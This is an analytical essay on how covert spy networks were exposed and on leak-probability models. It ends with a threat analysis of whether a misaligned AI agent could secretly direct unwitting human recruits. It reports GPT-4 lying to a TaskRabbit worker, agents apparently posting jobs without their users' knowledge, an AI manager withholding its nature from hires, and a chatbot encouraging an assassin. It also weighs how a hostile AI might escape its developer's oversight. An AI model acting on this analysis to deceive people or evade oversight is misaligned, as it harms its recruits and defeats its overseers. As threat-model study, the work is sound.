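Both men had reasons to exaggerate. Wolf was boasting about his own service, and Fischer had sued the CIA in 1996, alleging that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of a spy case. But two former CIA officials broadly confirmed the failure. Robert Gates, a former director, said double agents had duped the agency in Cuba and East Germany, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the problem had gone on for more than 20 years. The Stasi may have missed some genuine agents, but probably not many.

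The CIA did test its agents, and its opponents prepared for the tests. Havanna-Berlin Connection (2026), a blog that draws on Stasi files, reports that the Cubans asked the Stasi what it knew about how the CIA vetted agents from socialist countries, and for advice on training double agents to pass the vetting. As with SOE, the best evidence came from outside the network, this time from a defector.

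The agency declined to comment on Fischer's article. According to Fischer, it had earlier defended its false recruits by saying they had supplied some good intelligence even while under enemy control. That is very likely true, but it is a weak defence, because the Twenty Committee also gave Germany carefully chosen good intelligence every week.

In 1995 the CIA admitted that since 1986 it had issued 35 highly classified reports based on information from double agents under Moscow's control, and another 60 based on sources it suspected. Some of the false information reached three presidents. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, had betrayed the agency's genuine Soviet agents. Fischer wrote that the CIA kept running some of the replacements even though it knew they were frauds, which let its Soviet division hide that it had no real agents left.

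## How secret networks are exposed

Aldrich Ames earned $62,000 a year at the CIA and paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, list the purchase among the foolish mistakes that often gave American spies away. Even so, the FBI did not identify Ames until March 1993. It was already looking for a traitor in the CIA in 1987, but gave up in 1989 and started again in 1991.

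### Six routes

Money and company records are one of six main ways outsiders have found secret networks. These records can take years to expose a network, but they stay on file until somebody looks, as the names of the CIA's foundations did between 1964 and 1967.

Defectors and prisoners who confess can provide a list of names, as Florentino Aspillaga did when he told the CIA that its agents in Cuba were under Cuban control. Intercepted messages usually reveal less, perhaps a cover name and a date, but the senders may not realise that anyone else has read them.

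Interception is probably more important than public accounts suggest. Taylor and Snow point out that American prosecutors tried Julius Rosenberg without using the most damaging evidence against him, because it would have revealed secret methods. That evidence, decrypted Soviet cables, stayed secret until 1995. Before then, a historian would have credited confessions with exposing the whole chain from Fuchs to the Rosenbergs.

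A repeated technical pattern can connect things that look unrelated, such as websites built from the same code. Colleagues or relatives may also become suspicious. Engineers at Crypto AG did, and the former wife of John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to Moscow, reported him to the FBI. In other cases, the police have no reason to investigate until there is a death, a fire or an abduction, but by then they may have camera footage, witnesses and phone records to work with.

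The table sorts the main cases by route. "Unwitting" here means that a person did not know the principal, the purpose or both.

| Network or operation | How long it ran | How outsiders found out | Did an unwitting participant help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Orchestra in Berlin | 1941–1942 | Intercepted message | No |
| Soviet couriers to Los Alamos | 1944–1950 | Intercepted cable, then confessions | No |
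| German control of SOE's Dutch radios | 1942–1944 | Escaped prisoners | No |
| MI5's false Gestapo network | 1942 to at least 1946 | MI5's files, released in 2014 | No |
| Britain's double agents | 1939–1945 | Masterman's book of 1972 | No |
| CIA funding of the National Student Association | 1952–1967 | Insider, then tax records | Yes, after a colleague told him |
| Crypto AG | 1970–2018 | Leaked secret histories | Yes, but staff could only raise suspicions |
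| Cuba's double agents in the CIA | Almost three decades | Defector | No |
| The CIA's vaccination campaign | A few months in 2011 | Investigation after the raid | Probably, under questioning |
| Hyderabad cell | 17 months | Tapped phones, then confessions | No |
| Killing of Kim Jong-nam | Unclear | Airport cameras | Possibly, after arrest |
| ANOM | 2018–2021 | The FBI's own announcement | No |
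| London warehouse arson | About 10 months | Investigation after the fire | None known |
| Operation Spiderweb | At least 2 months | The attack itself | Yes, drivers called the police |

Unwitting people helped, or may have helped, expose the network in five of the fourteen cases. In three of those, the operation was already over. A principal should worry most about the case of Michael Wood of the National Student Association, who started out unaware and later brought down an operation that was still running.

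### One football site and 885 websites

In 2007 Gholamreza Hosseini, an Iranian engineer, wrote to the CIA through its public website. He was angry that firms linked to the security forces were taking his contracts. In their Reuters investigation, Schectman and Sharafedin (2022) report that an officer in Dubai later showed him a Persian-language football news site. When Hosseini typed a password into its search bar, a hidden message window opened.

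Iranian agents arrested him at Tehran airport in late 2010, as he was leaving to meet his handlers. He chewed and swallowed a memory card, but his interrogators already seemed to know everything. He spent almost ten years in prison.

The CIA gave each site to only one agent, so that a captured agent could expose only his own. But it had mass-produced the sites. Anyone who right-clicked on Hosseini's page could read code that contained the words "message" and "compose" and labelled the search bar "password". The agency had also bought hosting space in bulk, so many of the sites had consecutive IP addresses. An investigator who found one site could look for the same code elsewhere and check the neighbouring addresses, then wait to see who in Iran visited those sites.

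Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examined archived copies of the sites for Reuters, which reported more than 350 of them, at least two dozen apparently for agents in Iran. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* (2022) gives a fuller count of 885, all found by starting from a single site. They were in at least 29 languages and aimed at 36 or more countries, and most were active at various times between 2004 and 2013. Citizen Lab thought a motivated amateur could probably have mapped the network while it was online. *CIA 2010 covert communication websites*, a private research page, supports this by listing a few hundred likely sites found from nine published examples.

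China dismantled the CIA's network there over two years from late 2010. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) reports that China executed around 30 people, including some who were only close to agents. Former officials said the CIA used a temporary communications system for new sources, who might turn out to be double agents, and a separate main system for trusted sources, but an error connected the two. When the FBI and the National Security Agency tested the temporary system, they found that an expert with access to it could get into the main system. Some of the temporary system's digital links led back to the CIA's website.

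The websites may not explain all the losses. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, later pleaded guilty to conspiring to spy for China, and American investigators blamed a combination of causes. But the former officials told Foreign Policy that Lee could not have known the identities of all the lost agents, because the CIA compartmentalized that information so closely. Some of the agents had not been using the system. Once China had identified one agent, it could follow him to his handler and the handler to others.

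The evidence is weaker for Hosseini's own arrest. He was the only one of six former informants interviewed by Reuters who said he had used the websites, and Iran could have found him some other way. Another of the six, Mohammad Aghaei, said the CIA had him return to the American consulate in Istanbul. A former official said the agency already knew that Iran was watching the building.

The CIA did not fully understand that the system had failed until 2013, after many agents had disappeared. It had given its best sources custom-made equipment and, according to one former officer, used the websites for people "not worth the investment of advanced tradecraft". This saved money on each agent, but because the websites shared a design, even the least valuable agent could expose hundreds of others.

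### The phones in Milan

On 17 February 2003, a CIA team seized Hassan Mustafa Osama Nasr, an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar, as he walked to a mosque in Milan. They drove him to Aviano, an American air base in north-eastern Italy, and flew him through Germany to Egypt, where, he said, his jailers tortured him. The CIA told the Italian police, who had been investigating him, that he had probably gone to the Balkans.

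A passer-by had seen men force him into a van, but the police had little other evidence until April 2004, when Egypt briefly released him and he phoned his wife in Milan. The police were tapping her line and heard him describe the abduction.

The prosecutor, Armando Spataro, and his investigators then examined the records of mobile phones that had been near the street at about noon that day. The records showed which phones had been in contact, when, and through which masts, so the investigators didn't need to know what anyone had said. One group of phones had called mostly one another in the weeks before the abduction and went silent soon after it.

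An invented example shows why this pattern stood out. Suppose 10,000 innocent people's phones used the nearby masts that day. If one in a hundred belonged to a tight group of callers, and one in a hundred of those went out of use within days, only about one of the 10,000 would fit the pattern, while all of the team's phones would.

The masts also showed where the phones had gone. Some had travelled towards Aviano that afternoon, and one had called the American officer in charge of security at the base. At night the phones had been near particular hotels, so the police compared their movements with the guest registers. They found Americans whose stays matched, along with passport details and credit card numbers. Many of the names were false, but the police also traced Robert Seldon Lady, the CIA's chief in Milan, under his real name.

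An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence in 2009, and an appeal court convicted three more in 2013. None has served a prison term in Italy.

Buying phones for one operation made them conspicuous, though it had probably seemed a sensible way to keep the operation separate from the team's other work. A phone used only to call fellow conspirators stands out more than one also used to call a dentist and a pizzeria. False names were little help, since the investigators had started from how the phones were used and looked for the names afterwards.

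### How American spies were caught

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 people and draws on press reports, court records and other public sources. The table adds together its figures for three periods. It counts methods, not people, because the authorities often used more than one method on the same spy.

| Known method of detection | Times recorded | Share |
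|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 83 | 32% |
| Tip | 71 | 28% |
| Confession | 24 | 9% |
| Telephone tap | 19 | 7% |
| Offer to sell information | 18 | 7% |
| Other, including suspicious polygraph results and captured documents | 43 | 17% |

Herbig warns that the authorities often keep their methods secret, and that published explanations may be vague or doctored. The label "surveillance" also doesn't explain why the FBI was watching somebody. In some cases the FBI was simply watching an embassy. Taylor and Snow, who studied 139 Americans charged with spying, found at least 16 who had phoned or walked into the Soviet embassy since 1976. The FBI met every one of them, bought what they were selling and arrested them. Another man threw secret papers over the embassy wall with a note asking for money, but the Soviets thought the package was a bomb and called the fire brigade.

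Taylor and Snow found that 23% of the spies caught between 1945 and 1977 were on their first attempt, compared with 38% after that. They attributed much of the increase to a 1978 law that let a special court approve wiretaps in secret, so that prosecutors could use the evidence. Herbig's data suggest another explanation, since many of the spies who began in the 1980s were young servicemen who wanted money and had little idea how to spy. Both explanations could be true, but the FBI would probably have caught more people on their first attempt even without the new law.

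Long spying careers also seem to have become rarer. Of those who began before 1980, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began from 1990 onwards. Herbig calls the trend heartening, but some of the decline may come from her grouping people by when they started. Someone who began in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015 could not appear in her data.

PERSEREC, the Defense Department research centre that published Herbig's study, has since examined 83 cases in which people removed the department's property or information without permission. The newer study isn't a direct update of Herbig's, because it includes unclassified material and leaves out spies with no link to the department.

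Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex* reports comparable European figures from FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency. FOI reviewed 70 cases from 2008 to 2024, most of them instigated by Russia. The agency sees a growing mixture of one-time actors and networks, which fits the recent sabotage cases better than Herbig's data do. Most of the 209 people in her data knew they were breaking the law, so they are a poor guide to how often unwitting people give a network away.

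### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group could keep a secret. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories were implausible. A faked moon landing, for example, might have involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak. His formula has two steps:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. φ is the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a given year, and L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years.

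Grimes estimated p from PRISM, the American internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least a half after six years, and he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about the programme. These assumptions make p about 4 in a million. He acknowledged that far fewer people knew, but he wanted an estimate that favoured the conspirators.

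Now take 250 people and 48 years, the length of time the CIA owned all or part of Crypto AG, with p at 4 in a million:

φ = 1 − 0.999996²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001

L = 1 − e^(−48 × 0.001) ≈ 0.047

The chance of exposure is about 5%, but it depends heavily on p, and Grimes's examples give very different values of p. One example is the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which about 500 people might have known about.

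| Basis for p | p per person per year | Chance of exposure, 250 people over 48 years |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, if all 30,000 employees knew | 4 in a million | 5% |
| PRISM, if only 3,000 knew | 41 in a million | 39% |
| The FBI's forensic tests | 245 in a million | 94% |

The original article also contained a mathematical error. If nobody new joins a conspiracy, its members gradually die, and the article's graph showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. That is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays out. Readers attacked the equations in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), where Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published suitable models in 1972. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the second step with one that adds up the risk as the number of people changes:

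L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

When the number of people stays the same, this gives the same answer as before, so the 5% stands.

### What the formula leaves out

Grimes gives everybody the same value of p, the chance that a person exposes the secret in a given year. But one person can be more likely to expose it than all the others combined, so differences between people may not average out. Suppose 249 people each have a 4 in a million chance of exposing the secret in a year, and an angry former salesman has a 5% chance. He is about 50 times as likely to expose it as the others combined, and he raises the chance of exposure over 48 years from 5% to 91%.

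The formula also treats leaks as independent, but one leak often causes another. After Crypto AG fired Hans Bühler, for example, he sought out Peter Frutiger.

Unwitting people are harder to fit into Grimes's model. Grimes would count only those who know enough about the deception, and if that were 25 of the 250, the chance of exposure would fall to about 0.5%. But people outside that group can still say something revealing, and they have less reason to be careful. The risk they pose also changes over time, since a lorry driver may have nothing to report for two months and then see drones flying out of his trailer.

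Even people who realise what is happening may keep quiet. One Iranian told Reuters that when he applied for an American visa in Abu Dhabi, he met a supposed consular officer called Steve, who gradually began asking about Iran's aviation and defence industries. The man broke off contact, but reporting Steve to the Iranian authorities would have meant admitting what he had already said. Iran somehow found out and arrested him in 2015. Reuters could not confirm his account, but five former American officials confirmed that the CIA uses this method.

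A leak also has to reach somebody who will act on it. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist who eventually exposed the bureau's forensic tests, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. SOE failed to act on warnings from its own radio operators. Crypto AG survived Frutiger's statement to the police, Bühler's interviews and a newspaper investigation. Grimes counts only leaks that end the secret, so these failures don't contradict the formula. But they mean that p depends on the people who hear a leak as well as those who might cause one, so nobody can estimate p from the members' discretion alone.

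Finally, Grimes left out discovery by outsiders, so the 5% doesn't reflect the codebreakers, phone records and website addresses that exposed many of the networks described here.

### Networks nobody found

Historians know about secret networks that failed, and about some successful ones they learned of later from the networks' owners or from archives. They don't know how many others there were, so they can't calculate a success rate.

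Suppose historians know of 30 networks that opponents exposed and 10 that stayed hidden until an archive opened. The failure rate is 75% if there were no others, but only 30% if another 60 have never come to light. Historians would have the same 40 cases either way, so they couldn't tell from those cases which rate is right.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, a philosophical critique of Grimes, similarly objects to the claim in its title because it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. Grimes considered whether using exposed conspiracies had made his p too high, but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. That is plausible for PRISM but hard to check for conspiracies in general.

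The successes that become public are also a biased sample. Masterman was describing a victory, and Drozdov had a reputation to protect. A service has less reason to publish a success that would embarrass an ally or endanger someone still alive.

The same bias affects what the record suggests about methods. Taylor and Snow were amazed at how badly many of the spies in their data had worked, and worried that a careful one might be very difficult to catch. Michael Jonsson, who led an earlier study of European spies, called its 42 convictions the tip of an iceberg, according to FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022). George Koval, the Soviet agent at Oak Ridge, would not appear on any list of convictions because he returned to the Soviet Union in 1948 and never stood trial.

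## What AI agents have done when they hire or direct people

There seems to be no publicly known case of a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) running a network of unwitting people, though such a network could in principle exist undetected. The public evidence about AIs hiring or directing people consists of a famous test, a marketplace for odd jobs, two small businesses whose AI managers hired the staff, and some experiments on persuasion. In most of these, a person set the goal and the AI chose some of the means.

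### The worker who asked about robots

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one test, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to block software. It messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, who asked half-jokingly whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

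The testers supplied the goal, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser, although people often retell the episode as if GPT-4 had planned all of it. The testers also found that GPT-4 could not copy itself or gather resources on its own. The model did choose to lie that it had a vision impairment, which was plausible because it explained the one thing the worker had found odd, that the client could not solve a CAPTCHA.

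### 303 jobs on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar analysed the 303 job postings visible on 20 February. Of these, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through channels built for software. The site's data labelled the poster "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, so workers could not use the label to tell whether an AI agent had posted a job.

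Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse. The last column here is a judgement about the examples, not one of their findings.

| Kind of abuse | Postings | Example | Would the worker notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | Open Gmail accounts in bulk for $12 to $15 each | Probably |
| Impersonation | 4 | Pose as an engineer in job interviews for $60 an hour | Yes |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | Phone a public library and report the answers | Probably not |
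| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1 | Yes, but few would mind |
| Getting around login codes | 1 | Help with one-time passwords for $60 | Probably |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a particular link | Perhaps not |

These add up to 35, but the study reports 51 abusive postings in its test of screening rules and doesn't explain the difference. Abusive postings therefore made up either 12% or 17% of the sample. Some of them may also be innocent. Someone who hires a person to phone a library could be planning a fraud or compiling a directory of opening hours, and the caller couldn't tell which.

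Many people were interested in the postings, and some applied even for dubious tasks, as in the crowd-work experiments of 2014. One request for Gmail accounts drew 87 applications, and the request for help with one-time passwords drew 79. But few postings led to any recorded work. By the study's higher count, workers had filled 295 of 12,049 places, or about 2.4%. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a posting asked and sent proof, but was neither accepted nor paid.

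Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a posting made through a software channel doesn't prove that an autonomous AI wrote it. A person can use the same channel, or approve each posting an AI drafts. They looked for signs of automation and found an account that posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Other postings gave workers an address for results that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that software is more likely to make than a person. This is good evidence of automation, but not specifically of AI, because a simple script would produce the same signs.

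They call their evidence of AI agents acting against their users' wishes only "suggestive". One account, "Cursor Agent", posted seven programming and design jobs, possibly without the knowledge of the developer who was using it as a coding assistant. Another, "Clawdia", posted a job with no apparent human review, asking for an item to be delivered to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Krook quotes what is evidently the same posting: "My human David needs someone to meet him today". The worker was to bring a cold Pepsi to the door of a private club. David presumably knew about the arrangement, since he was going to receive the Pepsi in person.

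If one of these jobs had led to a crime, the AI could not have had criminal intent in the legal sense, and the worker might not have had it either. Krook argues that this would leave it unclear who was responsible.

### Luna hires shop assistants

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. In 2025 its agents ran vending machines in other companies' offices. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the agents could ask Andon Labs staff to do physical work, such as restocking, for a fee. In 2026 the company let two agents recruit their own workers.

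The first, Luna, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run a shop called Andon Market. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna decided to hire staff. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) reports that it advertised on Indeed and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews. The founders say they only watched. Luna sometimes offered a job after about three minutes, and it rejected people with strong computer science backgrounds because they had no retail experience.

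Luna did not always mention that it was an AI. It said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. SFist (2026) reports that Luna did not tell its two hires at the interview that an AI would be their only boss. Nobody seems to have ordered Luna to withhold this, so it is the clearest example here of an AI choosing to keep recruits unaware of something important.

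It was a mild example, however, because Luna told the truth when a candidate asked directly, unlike GPT-4 in 2023. The new employees would also have found out as soon as they started work, and their legal employer was Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay.

The discovery does not seem to have bothered those who stayed. In August one of them told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. Candidates who withdrew after learning about Luna might have reacted differently, but reporters didn't interview them.

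Luna was much worse at managing people than at hiring them. It lost track of the staff rota around the opening and had to find someone at the last minute. (SFist says this happened on opening day, while The Next Web says it was the day after.) When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but forgot that it had written an attendance policy.

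Andon Labs said that Luna had "needed a nudge". The company eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and decide whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Headlines about the first human fired by an AI therefore overstated Luna's role.

In June, two customers from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry department tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it, whereas Shakil Afridi could improvise at the gate in Abbottabad when his handlers' plan failed. The customers exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

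### Mona's eggs

The second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm and uses Google's Gemini. When it needed a barista, it advertised the job, read the applications, held phone interviews and made offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026). Mona then ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

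The baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf in view of customers. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Kajetan Grzelczak, whom Mona had hired, told AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit".

The staff could catch these mistakes because they knew what their supplies were for, unlike people in an unwitting network. Stronger models will presumably make fewer such mistakes. We can't learn much about secrecy from either business, because Andon Labs publicised both and nobody there was trying to hide a crime from the police.

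### A chatbot that encouraged an assassin

An AI has also encouraged a violent plan. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion on Replika, an app for creating AI friends, that he was an assassin and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot said it was impressed, called his purpose wise and assured him he could do it. Police caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Krook recounts the exchange and reports that the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but mistakenly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace.

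Chail came to the chatbot with a plan, and nothing suggests the chatbot had any goal beyond agreeing with him. But its reassurances resembled those that Islamic State's virtual planners gave recruits who wavered before an attack.

### Could an AI do a case officer's job?

In a speech in Prague in July 2023, Richard Moore, then head of MI6, argued that AI would make human agents more valuable, because they could reach secrets that machines searching public information could not. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, has since proposed a "digital case officer", an AI system that would help find, assess and cultivate potential agents. Neither offered test results, but other researchers have measured how well AI persuades people, which is an important part of a case officer's job.

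Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations, without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. On political questions, the AI moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite debaters, including four world champions. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers paid £140 an hour.

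The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants also rated the slower version as more human-like. Long, instant replies would give away an AI posing as a person, so it would have to slow down and lose its advantage, although it would still be as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

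The AI's 13-point effect had shrunk to about 2 points five to ten months later, and a new donation decision after four and a half months showed no detectable effect. That matters little to a handler who needs one task done soon, such as delivering a parcel. A handler who wants an agent for years would have to keep persuading him, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller step than burning down a warehouse.

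Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower and more secretive approach with a chatbot that 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks. Over eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' opinions of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure of attitudes shifted slightly. By comparison, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

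The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject, and did so in about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics, 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the argument. Those who encountered it changed their minds only a little. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

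Hackenburg and colleagues hid who was speaking but let the speaker argue openly, much as a false-flag recruiter does. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people knew they were talking to an AI but not what it was trying to achieve. The weak result of this second experiment suggests that an AI would struggle to change people's loyalties through occasional hints. The result is much weaker evidence about hiring, because an AI that wants a lorry driven to Chelyabinsk can offer to pay for it without changing the driver's opinions.

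## Where an AI differs from an intelligence service

Artem Timofeyev, who hired the lorry drivers for Ukraine's drone attack, had the government's support. It planned the operation with him and helped him calm a driver who had found the drones. An AI agent could have sent the drivers the same messages, but it would have had to find the money, the warehouse and the lorries by itself.

The AI agent in this comparison pursues a goal that its developer and users have not approved, and hires people who don't know that. An AI run by a spy service or a criminal gang can use that organisation's money and hiding places, so most of the differences disappear.

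| | Intelligence service | AI agent | Effect on an AI that wants its recruits unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home base | Its own country | Usually computers that belong to the people it is deceiving | Hurts |
| Money | A state budget | Whatever it can earn, steal or talk somebody into providing | Hurts |
| Documents | Real passports in false names | Good imitations, with no entry in an official register | Hurts |
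| Meetings | An officer can go | Somebody has to go in its place | Hurts, mostly in long relationships |
| Help after an arrest | Bail, lawyers, prisoner exchanges | Nothing a recruit could count on | Matters little to recruits who never expected help |
| Defectors | Any officer may become one | No human staff, though other copies of the AI may not cooperate | Helps |
| Records | Officers can give instructions aloud | Nearly every instruction passes through a computer | Hurts |
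| Number of recruits | Depends on how many handlers it has | Depends on computing power and money | Helps it recruit but makes a complaint more likely |
| Cover stories | Handlers rely on memory and files | It can search every earlier message | Helps |

### Sanctuary, money and papers

The people behind Privet Bot could lose every recruit they had in London without being in danger themselves. An AI agent is usually much more exposed, because it runs on computers in a data centre, and the centre's owner or the developer renting the computers could switch it off if they learned what it was doing.

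Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, accepts that this would make things harder for hostile AIs. He thinks they would need an "AI headquarters", and that human allies could rent servers and property for one. Because it would officially belong to a person, the authorities might find it hard to detect. But the AIs would need hidden helpers to get a safe base, and would have trouble running those helpers for long without one. The plan could still work, since Operation Spiderweb's drivers worked for at least two months without learning its purpose, but the AIs would have to recruit their first helpers from a place where the developer could be watching.

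A model that anyone can download is a partial exception, because it can run on any machine that is powerful enough, where its developer can't see it. The machine still has an owner, but the owner may pay much less attention than a large developer would.

An AI would also find it harder to pay people secretly. West German intelligence could secretly pay $1 million to get Hans Bühler out of an Iranian prison. As Krook points out, an AI agent needs its user's card details or login to hire somebody on an ordinary jobs website, so the user may see the payment. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these controls. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) warns that cryptocurrency lets AI agents raise capital, buy services and hire people in the physical world. But only 13 of the 303 postings on RentAHuman set their price in cryptocurrency, which suggests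 that most workers prefer ordinary money, or at least that employers think they do.

An AI can produce a convincing picture of a company certificate, but a landlord who looks up the company won't find it. States also have trouble keeping false identities believable. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank that proposed a digital case officer, observes that facial recognition and old online photographs can quickly connect an officer's false name to a real one. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) calls the old rule of "one country, one alias" dangerously obsolete. An AI has a small advantage because its invented persona has no real face behind it to recognise, but a careful person might notice that the persona has no old classmates or former employers.

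### The tradecraft paradox

Officers who recruit spies prefer to meet them, because a meeting is the best way to judge whether someone is reliable. But in Moscow or Beijing, a meeting may get the recruit killed. Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, argues that social media mostly doesn't solve this problem, even though it lets an officer befriend an official on another continent. He attributes this to what he calls the "tradecraft paradox".

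Any contact with an official in a closely watched state is risky, because the security service may notice it and arrest the official, or take over the official's account and reply as the official. A recruiter should therefore contact only officials he already has good reason to trust. But he needs contact to build that trust, and as the danger grows, he needs more trust and has fewer ways to build it.

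Adolf Tolkachev, who became one of the CIA's few successful agents in Moscow, first offered his services by walking up to cars with American number plates at petrol stations. CIA headquarters initially refused to let its officers meet him, because anyone behaving that way might already be under KGB control. He had also given them very little evidence of what he knew.

The danger remains when people communicate by email or messaging app. American security officials once took over a diplomat's email exchange with a Russian operative and arranged a meeting with the operative. Russian media reported in 2016 that two fraudsters had offered the CIA fake military secrets through its website. Russia requires companies to keep the content of messages for six months and data about who contacted whom for three years, so a recruit can be caught long after a conversation ends.

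Online recruitment is easier in open countries. In 2017 Germany's domestic security service accused China of targeting more than 10,000 Germans through social networks such as LinkedIn, and said that the contacts were hard to tell from ordinary ones.

The paradox matters little when the AI wants a parcel delivered. The AI isn't asking the courier to knowingly betray anyone, and if he doesn't turn up, it can hire another. The paradox matters much more if the AI needs one particular person, such as an engineer with access to a guarded building. An AI running on its developer's servers also faces something like Moscow conditions wherever its recruit lives, because the people it is deceiving can read its side of the conversation.

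SCSP's paper quotes Richard Moore, the former MI6 chief, who called the bond between a spy and a handler "uniquely stubbornly human", but it still predicts that AI will build rapport with possible recruits over long periods. In its fictional example, which a language model wrote, the AI finds and befriends a foreign researcher online. It then passes him to a human officer, who meets him in person, whereas an AI agent acting alone has no officer to take over.

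An AI could hire somebody to attend a meeting or check that a job had been done, but then another person could describe the operation to the police. It couldn't rely much on photographs either. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, former agency case officer Mulligan (2026) warns that agents who invent intelligence can now produce convincing pictures and documents without a spy service's help. A worker could use the same AI tools to fake a delivery, which would make it harder for an AI to control its recruits.

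### After an arrest

Mulligan writes that when police catch an intelligence officer with an agent, the best outcome is expulsion for the officer and prison for the agent. Services can still help agents they value. Shakil Afridi's family, for example, had American visas.

An AI agent has no embassy and no prisoners to exchange, so it would struggle to recruit someone who understood the danger and wanted a promise of rescue. This matters little when it hires an unaware courier, who doesn't think he will need rescuing. If he is arrested, though, he has no reason to protect his employer and a strong incentive to hand over his phone.

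### No staff to defect

Several of the deceptions in this history ended because somebody at the centre changed sides or sold what he knew. Harold Nicholson, who taught at the CIA's training school, sold Moscow the names of his trainees. A single AI agent has no colleague who can betray it. This is probably its most important advantage, because compartmentalization offers little protection against someone who knows the whole operation.

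Several copies of an AI may be less reliable conspirators than one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Claude booking a flight for the same trip, one told to book it to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. They are the same model, but their goals are incompatible. Copies that are unsure of one another's intentions would have reason to hedge, and one that controls money might give the others only narrow permissions. This would be a form of compartmentalization, with the usual drawback that each copy knows less about the job.

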